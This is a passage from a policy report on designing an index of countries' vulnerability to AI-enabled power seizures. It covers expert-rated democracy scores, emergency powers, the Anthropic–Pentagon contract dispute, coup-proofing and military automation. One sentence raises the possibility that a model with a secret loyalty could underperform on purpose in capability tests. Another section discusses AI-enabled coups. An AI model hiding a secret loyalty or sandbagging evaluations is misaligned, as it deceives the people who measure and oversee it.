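**Access for courts, legislatures and the press.** A legal right to inspect government AI is easy to look up, but it may have little effect in practice. Tran notes that regulators can have strong powers but too few qualified staff to use them. Oversight can also be too slow. In a podcast episode by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed will still work against huge AI workforces. For example, if a court takes eight months to rule on a surveillance programme,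 the programme may already have achieved its purpose.

The indicator could therefore have three parts: whether courts and parliament are allowed to see a system's instructions and records, whether they have staff who understand this material, and whether they can use AI as capable as the government's own. For the press, the index's builders could check whether journalists can obtain contracts and audit reports. Niu proposes that AI systems log which documents they left out and why, which would give courts, parliament and journalists a record to inspect.

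AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. In April 2025, Forethought estimated that this delay lasts months and found no requirement for companies to disclose what their internal models could do. This lead matters little when progress is slow, but it could be a large advantage if AI speeds up AI research.

Outsiders can sometimes see part of the delay between a company having a model and the public getting one of the same class. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, and the public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, about two months later. The full delay was longer, because Anthropic had its model before its partners did. The gap in test scores would be a better measure than the gap in months, but outsiders can't be sure of the scores either, since a model with a secret loyalty could underperform on purpose. This indicator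 belongs in the scores for companies.

Many of these entries will be blank, especially for armies and intelligence services. Tran's rule is to treat a blank as unknown, not as proof that a capacity is absent. This is sensible because a contract may exist but be secret.

### What AI can already do

Much of the danger depends on abilities that AI may not have yet. The clearest public tests of these abilities concern hacking, which matters because an attacker who broke into enough autonomous weapons at once could turn some against the government and disable the rest.

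AI models' cyber skills have improved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models in 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually require ten years' experience. The institute also runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

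OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, though the simulated network had no active defences. This makes the ability less exclusive to any one company. The institute thinks such skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. An index that tracked only declared cyber-weapons programmes would therefore miss companies that acquired the ability without trying.

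Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a later test report, compares the OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on challenges that require finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% for the easy ones and from 17% to 39% for the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. On a separate test of complete attacks, where the model must plan and recover from its mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

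Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, as OpenAI defines it. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a single broad goal.

Tests show that AI can already find unknown flaws in real products and carry out attacks with many steps. They don't show that it could take over an army, and they don't cover robot soldiers, political strategy or mass persuasion. A coup that relied on hacking military systems would also require those systems to be autonomous and widespread enough, and in April 2025 Forethought judged that they were not yet. The index should therefore record how many autonomous weapons each country has in service, alongside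 what the best models can do.

AI's hacking ability can also either raise or lower vulnerability, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for the people who repair them. Forethought recommends that governments and AI companies use strong cyber AI to secure critical systems before such AI spreads widely. The skill of the best models, like the number of frontier projects, can't help rank Portugal against France. An index could instead compare countries by whether the agency defending each government's networks has models as capable as the best ones inside the AI companies.

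## Legal limits on the executive and emergency powers

Executive constraints are the powers of courts, legislatures and other bodies to stop the head of government. They matter to the index even where very few people control a country's AI, because a minister who can redirect police software on his own is less dangerous if a court can make him stop. Political scientists have measured these constraints for decades, but their measures leave out the laws that decide who can give orders to an AI supplier.

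### Polity and V-Dem

The older measure comes from Polity, a dataset of political regimes from the US-based Center for Systemic Peace. Its coders give each country a yearly score from 1 to 7. A 1 means the executive has unlimited authority, 3 means slight to moderate limits, 5 means substantial limits, and 7 means other bodies are at least as powerful as the executive. Even numbers are for cases in between. The scale is easy to explain and the data cover two centuries, but the latest edition stops in 2018. The scores also barely distinguish between established democracies. For example, Portugal and the United States both had a 7 in the early 2000s.

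Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes finer scores and updates them every year. It draws on more than 4,200 experts and covers 202 countries and territories, according to Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*. Two of its indices, each running from 0 to 1, measure executive constraints directly:

- Judicial constraints combine five indicators: whether the executive respects the constitution, whether it complies with the high court and with other courts, and how independent the high court and the lower courts are.
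- Legislative constraints combine four: whether the legislature questions officials, whether it investigates the executive in practice, whether bodies such as the auditor or chief prosecutor would do so, and whether opposition parties can take part in oversight.

### From five opinions to one score

About five experts independently rate each country each year. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) point out in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* that averaging these ratings can mislead, because experts differ in how much they know and how they read the scale. One Portuguese lawyer may reserve the top mark for a perfect parliament, while another gives it to any parliament that meets regularly.

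V-Dem uses an item response model to separate the state of a country from the habits of the people rating it (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026, *The V–Dem Measurement Model*). Such models come from educational testing, where they separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

The model assumes that each country has a true level of, say, legislative oversight in a given year. Nobody observes this level, which we can call z. Each expert has personal cut-points along the hidden scale and gives a 4 if the country seems to lie above the highest one, a 3 if it seems to lie between the top two, and so on. Each expert also perceives the country with some error. The chance that an expert gives a score of k or lower is

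*P(score ≤ k) = Φ(β × (γₖ − z))*

where γₖ is that expert's cut-point between k and k + 1, β is the expert's reliability, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose z is 1. A strict expert with a top cut-point of 1.5 and a reliability of 1 gives the country a 4, the top mark, with probability 1 − Φ(0.5), or about 0.31. A lenient expert with the same reliability and a top cut-point of 0.5 gives it a 4 with probability 0.69. By the strict expert's own standard the country doesn't deserve a 4, and the chance that this expert gives one by mistake falls to 0.16 with a reliability of 2 and rises to 0.40 with a reliability of 0.5.

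V-Dem then estimates, from the ratings alone, the levels, cut-points and reliabilities that together best explain them. Experts whose ratings tend to match their peers' get a higher reliability, and their ratings count for more. To tell a strict expert from a bad government, V-Dem needs experts who have rated the same things, so it asks some of them to rate several countries or to score short descriptions of imaginary ones.

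A simulation produces many plausible values of z for each country and year. Their median is the score, and their spread is the uncertainty range. A second statistical model combines the indicators into the two indices.

V-Dem treats a difference between two scores as real if their ranges don't overlap. This is a fairly lenient test, because the published ranges cover only about 68% of the plausible values. If two countries were truly equal and their errors were independent and of the same size, their ranges would still fail to overlap about one time in six. Builders of a power-seizure index should carry the whole range through their calculations, not just the middle value.

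### The United States in 2025

A country's institutional scores can fall very quickly. V-Dem's liberal democracy index combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and judicial and legislative constraints on the executive. The American score was 0.79 in 2023, about 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The 24% fall in the last year moved the country from 20th to 51st of 179. According to Nord and colleagues, a decline this large took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Narendra Modi about a decade in India.

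Legislative constraints fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4, the indicator for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, and the indicator for oversight of the executive by other bodies fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues note that the administration cancelled or reallocated money Congress had appropriated and dismissed independent inspectors general at 17 or more agencies.

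The 2025 score may even be too high. V-Dem's experts reassess most election indicators only in election years, so it still reflects the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair. The next edition will be the first to cover the November 2026 midterms.

Index builders often average several years of data to smooth out noise, but here that would hide the change. A three-year average for the United States would be

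*(0.79 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 3 ≈ 0.70*

which describes a considerably healthier country than the 2025 score does. Even the latest score is late. V-Dem published its 2025 data in March 2026, so an index released that December would describe Congress as it was a year earlier. V-Dem also recalculates all its past scores with each edition, so the builders need to record which edition they used, or an apparent change could be a revision.

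### Whether experts have become gloomier

Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that expert ratings may exaggerate recent democratic decline. They looked at measures that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. One explanation is that experts have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they read so much about threats to democracy.

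The item response model can't easily correct for all the experts becoming stricter together, because it adjusts for one expert's strictness by comparing her ratings with the others'. If every expert's cut-points rise by 0.3 in the same year, the estimated score falls by about 0.3 on the hidden scale although nothing in the country has changed, and the uncertainty range need not get any wider.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that countable facts cover only part of democracy. For example, a government can intimidate judges and journalists for years and still lose an election. They also found little evidence that growing pessimism explains the trend in V-Dem's data.

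The objection still seems serious to me for small changes in any index, because a drop of 0.03 could easily reflect mood. It is much less convincing for the United States in 2025.

In one year, the US score for legislative constraints fell by 0.25, while judicial constraints fell by 0.06 and freedom of association by 0.03. General pessimism among raters should have lowered all the scores by similar amounts. Index builders can guard against drift in the ratings by publishing a few countable facts beside them, such as how many court orders the government has defied.

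### Emergency powers on paper and in use

An executive can also escape constraints legally, by declaring an emergency. The Comparative Constitutions Project, which codes the text of national constitutions since 1789, records who may declare an emergency, who must approve it, on what grounds, and whether the government may then suspend rights. Portugal's constitution, for example, allows the president to declare a state of emergency only with parliament's authorisation, and for at most 15 days at a time.

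*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, 2018) presents an Index of Emergency Powers based on constitutional provisions. The index has six elements. Two are who declares an emergency and who has to approve it. The other four are whether the executive gains the power to dissolve parliament, to suspend basic rights, to censor the media and to expropriate property. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the constitution gives the executive more power.

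*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021), which covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a declared state of emergency. If the usual yearly risk were 4%, it would rise to 7%. Emergencies may not cause all of this increase, since wars and economic crises can lead to both emergencies and democratic decline, and a leader who already wants more power has a reason to declare an emergency. Still, a current state of emergency is easy to observe and belongs in the index as a warning sign.

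An index that codes only constitutions would miss most US emergency powers, because they are in ordinary laws. The US constitution has almost no emergency provisions beyond allowing the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court. One of the ordinary laws, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The US government threatened to use it against an AI company in 2026.

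### When an AI supplier refused

The dispute was between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and that the usage policy for the department's work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

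In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause.

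On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day.

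The law Hegseth cited requires the secretary to consult officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. But the four-page memorandum justifying the label is dated 2 March and the formal determination 3 March, both after the announcement. The court found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the department had considered. A coder who read only the statute would have recorded the executive as constrained.

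On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the statute, although the department remained free to choose its own suppliers. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

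Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that the D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the label, citing an active military conflict. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

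The government has a serious argument. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Company leaders might also attempt a power seizure, so a firm able to switch off an army's AI would itself be a danger.

According to the California court, Anthropic could not see, change or shut down the models once the department had them, and its limits on their use existed only in the contract. This makes the supplier less of a threat, but it also makes its refusal a weaker safeguard, because Anthropic could not have detected a breach. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the concentration of power through AI. But nobody was trying to seize the state, and for the index the dispute is mainly evidence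 of which legal tools an executive has.

The government's legal power to compel AI companies remains untested because it never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The executive has a strong position on usage limits, since it has little need to compel a company if it can buy from others. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns.

The dispute did not test whether an executive can automate agencies without the legislature's consent. The closest evidence comes from the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump set up by executive order and which began mass layoffs and voluntary departures. Nord and colleagues cite estimates that more than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025. If an executive can reduce its staff that much without a new law, replacing some of them with AI may need little more than a procurement contract.

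### Questions a coder could answer

Lawyers could code most of these powers from statutes, contracts and rulings. In the table, "yes" always means weaker limits on the executive.

| Question | United States, November 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Can the executive compel an AI company to supply a model without a new law? | Disputed | Threatened under the Defense Production Act, never tried |
| Can it make "any lawful use" a condition of AI contracts? | Yes | Hegseth's January memorandum |
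| Can it blacklist an AI supplier without a prior hearing? | Disputed | Two courts, two laws, opposite results |
| Can a blacklisting last indefinitely without a vote in the legislature? | Yes | The March label had no end date, and the law requires only notice to Congress |
| Can it forbid private firms to deal with a blacklisted supplier? | No | The California court found no legal authority for this |
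| Can it replace officials with AI without the legislature's consent? | Disputed | Large staff cuts in 2025, but no direct test |
| Do courts or the legislature get AI through an executive agency? | Yes | A 2025 agreement by the General Services Administration covered all three branches |
| Do suppliers' usage limits rest on contract alone? | Yes | Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically |

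Disputed answers should widen the score's range rather than count as half a point. With four yeses, three disputed answers and one no, the American score would run from 4/8 to 7/8, or 0.50 to 0.88. Most of the questions came from the dispute, so they probably make the United States look worse than a neutral list would. The index's builders should test the questions on a dozen other countries before settling the wording.

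Coders should also record separately whether the executive has recently broken a rule. Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic, but he gave the order anyway. Coders should date each answer too. On 28 August 2026 a coder could reasonably have answered "no" to the question about blacklisting without a hearing, but four weeks later the answer was "disputed".

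## Control over the armed and security forces

A court ruling against a head of government has little effect if the armed and security forces ignore it, so the index also has to record who commands them. Most research on this subject studies coup-proofing, the steps a ruler takes to make a coup by the armed forces harder. The most common step is counterbalancing, or setting up rival armed bodies outside the regular military, such as a presidential guard. Researchers measure counterbalancing in several ways but disagree about what it achieves, and none of their measures was designed for forces that include autonomous weapons.

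### How a rival force stops a coup

In 2019 an army lieutenant, Kelly Ondo Obiang, tried to take power in Gabon. The political scientist Hwalmin Jin notes in *Coup-proofing* (2024) that armed forces under the interior minister, including the national gendarmerie, were crucial in stopping him.

Rival forces could hinder a coup in two ways. They make a plot harder to organise, because the plotters have to win over commanders they rarely meet, and because a presidential guard or secret police can watch the army and report to the leader through its own channels. They also give some armed people a reason to fight back, since the guard has its own interests and may lose its position if the army takes over.

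De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, compared the two explanations using cross-national data and sixteen case studies, and found that the incentive to resist matters more. This fits Singh's account of coups, in which plotters win by convincing everyone that the outcome is already settled, which is hard to do while a guard unit is still fighting them.

### Counting the forces

The simplest measure would be the number of armed forces in a country, but that would treat a palace guard of 200 as equal to an army of 100,000. The effective number of forces corrects for size:

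*effective number = 1 / Σs²*

where s is each force's share of all personnel. Suppose an army has 60% of a country's armed personnel, a gendarmerie 30% and a presidential guard 10%. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46, so the effective number is 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2. Three forces of equal size would give exactly 3, and a single army would give 1. The formula is the inverse of the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of supplier concentration, and political scientists had already used it to count political parties.

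Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, studied coup-proofing in ground forces and found that the more a country coup-proofs relative to its opponent, the worse it does on the battlefield. They think this is because coup-proofing weakens officers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder for units to coordinate.

The effective number doesn't measure a country's underlying risk of a coup. Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer proposed a measure of this in 2003, called structural coup risk, based on the strength of civil society, the regime's legitimacy and the history of coups. They kept it separate from coup-proofing, which matters because a ruler who fears a coup may create a guard in response. A simple comparison could then make guards look like a cause of coups.

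For a long time, researchers took their counts of forces mostly from *The Military Balance*, a yearly reference book that was not designed for comparing such counts across countries. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) introduced the State Security Forces dataset, which applies the same criteria to 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and records how each force is commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed.

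Jin used De Bruin's data to build a broader score for 76 countries from 1965 to 2005. It has 16 yes-or-no indicators:

- Eight concern security forces. Six of them record whether the country has a presidential guard, secret police, militarised police, interior troops, a militia or border guards. The other two record whether any units report through a body separate from the regular military, and whether any such units are stationed within 60 miles of the capital.
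- Six record whether civilians or serving officers hold particular cabinet posts, including defence and the interior.
- One records a purge of military officers, and one a cut in military spending.

An item response model, the kind V-Dem uses for expert ratings, combines the answers and gives more weight to indicators that better distinguish heavily coup-proofed regimes from the rest. Of the eight force indicators, separate command and nearness to the capital distinguished them best. Both were also rare, while even lightly coup-proofed regimes often had a militarised police.

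Jin found that the score correlated moderately (0.54) with a measure of civilian control of the military and hardly at all (0.09) with a measure of how far a leader has consolidated power. The second result is a warning that a country can be well protected from its officers whether its leader is weak or dominant.

The other check was whether countries with higher scores had fewer coups. They did, but this validates the score only if we assume that coup-proofing works.

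### Does counterbalancing work?

| Study | What it measured | Coup attempts | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) | Effective number of ground forces | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Same study | Paramilitary forces | Fewer | Attempts succeed less often |
| Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* | Division of the military into rival organisations | Fewest at about two equally strong forces | No robust pattern |
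| De Bruin (2018) | Security forces that counterbalance the military | No fewer, and more likely in the year after a new force appears | Attempts succeed less often |
| Jin | 16-indicator score | Fewer | Fewer, but not after allowing for democracy and income |

Jonathan Powell concluded that coup-proofing deters coups. De Bruin's results contradict him on coup attempts, though both found that some kinds of rival force make attempts more likely to fail. Böhmelt and Pilster offer one reason for the disagreement. If coup risk falls as the military divides into two equal forces and rises again with further division, a researcher testing only for a linear relationship could find no effect.

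Their turning point is no guarantee against a coup, however. In March 2012 Mali had about 7,350 soldiers and 7,800 paramilitaries, which gives an effective number of almost exactly 2 if the paramilitaries count as one force. Soldiers still overthrew the president that month.

The type of force also seems to matter. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that new popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. An effective number of forces would not distinguish a militia from a guard of the same size.

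De Bruin's result on failed coup attempts is the most relevant to an index of vulnerability. Jin's figures are less direct because they count successful coups per year, which depends on both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. Builders of the index should therefore record counterbalancing as protection against officers, but not assume that it makes attempts rarer.

They should also record separately whether a force is new. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts would succeed. Its yearly risk of a successful coup is 2%. A new guard cuts the success rate to 35%, but resentment in the army raises the chance of an attempt to 6% for one year. The risk that year is

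*0.06 × 0.35 ≈ 0.021*

or slightly higher than before. If attempts then return to 4%, the risk falls to 1.4%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a measure could protect a government in the long run and do nothing for it in the first year. Some of the extra attempts may also have other causes, since rulers may be more likely to create a new force when they already expect trouble.

In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin says that having several security forces makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. The index wouldn't show this risk, because it affects how much harm an attempt does rather than how easily it succeeds, but a government should know about it before creating a guard to improve its score.

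### One indicator, two signs

The larger problem is that Jin's score and most of the others measure how well the ruler is protected. Jin's model requires every indicator to push the score in the same direction, so secret police and purges always count as extra protection. This is reasonable in a study of coups, but in an index that also covers executive takeovers, it would make a country look less vulnerable when its leader removes the people who might stop him.

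In Zaire, for example, Mobutu Sese Seko took power in a coup in 1965 and later surrounded himself with rival forces, including a Special Presidential Division and a Civil Guard. They helped keep him in office for more than 30 years. An index that measured only the risk of officers seizing power would have counted the creation of these forces as an improvement.

The index therefore needs to enter many of these indicators twice, with a sign for each type of perpetrator:

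| Indicator | Vulnerability to military officers | Vulnerability to the leader in office |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential guard outside army command | Lowers it | Raises it if the guard obeys the leader alone |
| Secret police that watch the army | Lowers it | Raises it: they can watch judges and opponents too |
| Militarised police under a ministry | Lowers it | Depends on whether the leader can bypass the minister |
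| Civilian defence and interior ministers | Lowers it | Depends on whether they are independent of the leader |
| Purge of officers | Probably lowers it | Raises it: officers who would refuse an illegal order may go first |
| Cut in military spending | Disputed | Little effect |

The evidence for the officers' column is stronger than the evidence for the leader's column. Researchers have tested the officers' column against hundreds of coup attempts, although the evidence for the purge entry is weaker than for the others. The leader's column rests mainly on reasoning about who would have to cooperate, with some support from De Bruin, who says in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that counterbalancing can create incentives for repression against civilians. The effects in the two columns may also differ in size. A guard of 500 might hold a palace against mutinous troops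 for a day but be unable to subdue a country for its president.

Military spending is better left out of the index. Jin treats budget cuts as protective because they leave officers with fewer resources for a coup. Powell treats generous budgets as protective because contented officers have less reason to attempt one, and his results support this for coup attempts. Both could be right, in which case a single figure for military spending would be of little use.

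Whether a militarised police force raises or lowers vulnerability depends on its chain of command. Portugal's National Republican Guard answers to the interior ministry in peacetime, so it could act as a counterweight to the army, and it could help a prime minister seize power only if the minister and the guard's officers cooperated. De Bruin's dataset records how each force is commanded, so coders could use it to distinguish such a force from one that takes orders directly from a president. Jin's indicators don't make this distinction, because they count a force as independent of the army whoever else it answers to.

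### Old data

Jin's scores end in 2005 and De Bruin's dataset ends in 2010. An index that relied on them in 2026 would miss, for example, Russia's National Guard, which was created in 2016 and reports directly to the president. Jin also left out countries that were democracies throughout the period, reasoning that they face little risk of a coup, so the United States has no score.

Researchers have published more since, but nothing that brings the worldwide count of forces up to date:

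- Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2026), in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013*, introduce a dataset on disloyalty within security forces. It comes closer than a count of forces to the behaviour the index cares about, which is whether armed people refuse to go along, but it covers only periods of organised resistance.
- Thurber, in *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project*, rates how far different ethnic groups take part in Middle Eastern militaries from 1946 to 2013. This could help show whether a force is loyal to the leader's own group.
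- *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) asks how dictators manage to divide their forces without provoking retaliation, and starts from the idea that timing is essential. It supports coding the date of each new force as well as its existence.

Powell and Thyne keep their list of coup attempts up to date, but the data on security forces that could help explain those attempts is older. Index builders could update it themselves. De Bruin's dataset has about 3.4 forces per country, so the 27 countries in the CORDA pilot would need entries for roughly 90 forces. A small team could code the forces that governments acknowledge in a few months. Secret units would take longer, and coders would never find all of them.

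### What automation does to a headcount

Even a current count of personnel would become misleading as armies automate. The effective number is informative only if personnel are a fair measure of a force's strength. Suppose the country with 60%, 30% and 10% shares has 100,000 armed personnel, and its presidential guard replaces 8,000 of its 10,000 members with 20,000 armed drones. The guard would probably be much stronger, but its share of personnel would drop to about 2%, and the effective number would fall from 2.2 to 1.9, as if the guard had nearly disappeared.

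Counting each drone as a soldier would raise the number to 2.5 but would not improve the measure, because surveillance drones and armed drones are not equivalent and neither can refuse an order. De Bruin found that rival forces work mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist. Drones have no such reason, because they have no jobs to lose if the army takes over. A drone fleet is a counterweight only if a different person controls it, so a second fleet under the same office adds nothing.

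The 60-mile rule would also need replacing. It made sense when troops had to reach the capital by road, but drones based much further away could arrive in an hour or two. Coders could instead ask whether a unit could reach the seat of government before anyone outside its chain of command could respond.

Builders can keep the formula and change what it counts. Suppose the shares of 60%, 30% and 10% now describe a country's autonomous weapons, weighted by some agreed measure of firepower. Coders could then group them by who controls them:

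| Grouped by | Example | Shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Army, gendarmerie, guard | 60, 30, 10 | 2.2 |
| Person who can order them alone | The president commands both the gendarmerie and the guard | 60, 40 | 1.9 |
| Supplier of the software | The army and the guard use the same company's model | 70, 30 | 1.7 |

If a software update also let the president command the army's weapons directly, the second figure would drop to 1 and the first would stay at 2.2. The third figure belongs in the score for company leaders.

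A sum of squares gives small forces little weight. In the original example, the guard contributes only 0.01 of the 0.46. But Davidson thinks a takeover could succeed with 10% of military systems loyal to the leader if the other 90% did nothing. The index should therefore also report the largest share that one person can direct alone, and whether anyone could order the rest to intervene in time.

Different people may be able to deploy drones inside the country, approve an attack, change the drones' targeting rules or update their software. Coders should ask about each of these powers separately and base the score on the weakest control, because requiring a minister's approval for every attack does not protect a fleet well if one engineer can remove the approval step.

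Forethought's idea of requiring several officials to approve an order protects against a lone officer, but much less against a president who can quickly dismiss them all. Coders should count approvals only from people whom the person giving the order cannot remove quickly, such as a judge or a member of the legislature. If three people must normally agree but a president can act alone in an emergency, coders should record the number who must agree as one.

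Coders should record separately how many people it takes to stop the weapons. A fleet is safer if many people must agree before it acts and any one of several can halt it. But an officer who can switch off the guard's drones could remove the main obstacle to a coup, so this indicator too needs opposite signs for power seizures by officers and by the leader.

Besides counting the underlying models, coders should look at who maintains and updates the software, because a contractor that can send updates to both the army and the guard could change both forces' software at once.

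Armies will refuse to answer many of these questions. Where the law or published doctrine states an approval rule, coders can record it, but they should give the country a range of required approvers from one person to the official number. An auditor's report or a legislative hearing could justify narrowing the range.

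## Personal rule and concentration among elites

Personalism is the degree to which power belongs to a leader personally rather than to a party, army or office. It matters for the index because it shows how few people need to agree before a leader can act, even without any automation.

It also affects how readily those people agree. In the earlier example, a seizure needed 50 people who each went along with probability 0.9, and the chance that all of them did was about half a percent. If the leader has filled their posts with loyalists and the probability is 0.98, the chance becomes

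*0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36*

or about the same as if AI had replaced 40 of the original 50.

### Scoring dictators

The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built the best-known score of personal rule for their 2018 book *How Dictatorships Work*. For each year of a dictatorship, coders answer eight questions. Four are about whether the leader created the ruling party, chooses its executive committee, uses that committee as a rubber stamp, and gives out high office for personal loyalty. The other four are about whether he personally controls the security apparatus, promotes officers for loyalty, purges officers, and has his own paramilitaries.

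An item response model combines the answers, as in Jin's coup-proofing score. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1, and the data end in 2010. Half of the questions overlap with the indicators for the armed forces, so an index that uses both would count the same purge or presidential guard twice.

*Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies* (Sumner and Gandhi 2020) also scores only autocracies. Its measure relies more on offices, such as how many posts the ruler holds and whether his relatives hold any, and less on coercion. The scores end in 2008.

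These two scores often disagree. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu 2025) compared six measures of personalism among autocracies and found correlations between pairs of 0.12 to 0.46. The correlation between the two scores above was about 0.13. By comparison, eight measures of whether a country is an autocracy correlated at 0.73 or more. The paper turned each personalism measure into a yes-or-no indicator, which may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. The six measures broadly agree that Pinochet's Chile was personalist but disagree about Mao's China.

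The choice of measure can also change a research result. Blattman and colleagues used six measures to test whether personalist autocracies grow more slowly than other autocracies. With two of them, income per person was about 1% lower in personalist autocracies in the first year after a change of regime. With the other four, the difference was not statistically significant, and with three of those, estimated income was higher in personalist autocracies.

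### Scoring elected leaders

Elected leaders rarely have private armies, so researchers assess personal rule in democracies by looking at leaders' parties. *Personalist ruling parties in democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines a party as personalist if it exists to advance the leader's career and the leader controls it more than its other senior figures do. The *Ruling Party Personalism Data Set* covers the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020.

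*Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) uses a closely related index of ten items. Eight record the leader's history before taking office, including whether he created the party that backed him, how long he had belonged to it and which posts he had held. The other two are expert ratings of how far the party serves one person's will and how far the government portrays its leader as extraordinary.

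Whether the leader created the party is one of the two most informative items for measuring personalism, and a one-unit rise in personalism multiplies the odds of it by about 12. The least informative item is whether he once held office as an independent, where the same rise multiplies the odds by only 1.7. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez, who created his own party, scores 2.55 on personalism, while Carlos Andrés Pérez, who rose through an established party, scores −1.34.

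Most of the items describe conditions from before the leader took office, so the score can serve as an early warning and doesn't simply measure the damage it is meant to predict. But it changes little once a leader is in power, so it would largely miss a party that came under its leader's control after the election.

V-Dem is up to date and covers both democracies and autocracies, but most of the ratings in its presidentialism index also feed its indices of judicial and legislative constraints. The presidentialism index adds ratings of the legislature's control of its own finances and the election authority's independence. A vulnerability index that included all three V-Dem indices would count the shared ratings twice. Builders can check for this overlap in V-Dem's (2026) list of the indicators behind each index.

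V-Dem's neopatrimonialism index adds clientelism (handing out favours for political support) and corruption to presidentialism. V-Dem (2018) reported that neopatrimonial rule does not necessarily stop democracies in Africa from surviving, which is a reason to leave neopatrimonialism out of the vulnerability index.

| Measure | Covers | Last year | Chile under Pinochet | United States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
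| Geddes, Wright and Frantz | Autocracies | 2010 | Personalist | No score |
| Sumner and Gandhi | Autocracies | 2008 | Personalist | No score |
| Frantz and colleagues | Democracies | 2020 | No score | No score |
| V-Dem presidentialism | Both | 2025 | Personalist | Probably up on 2024, as ratings of oversight fell |
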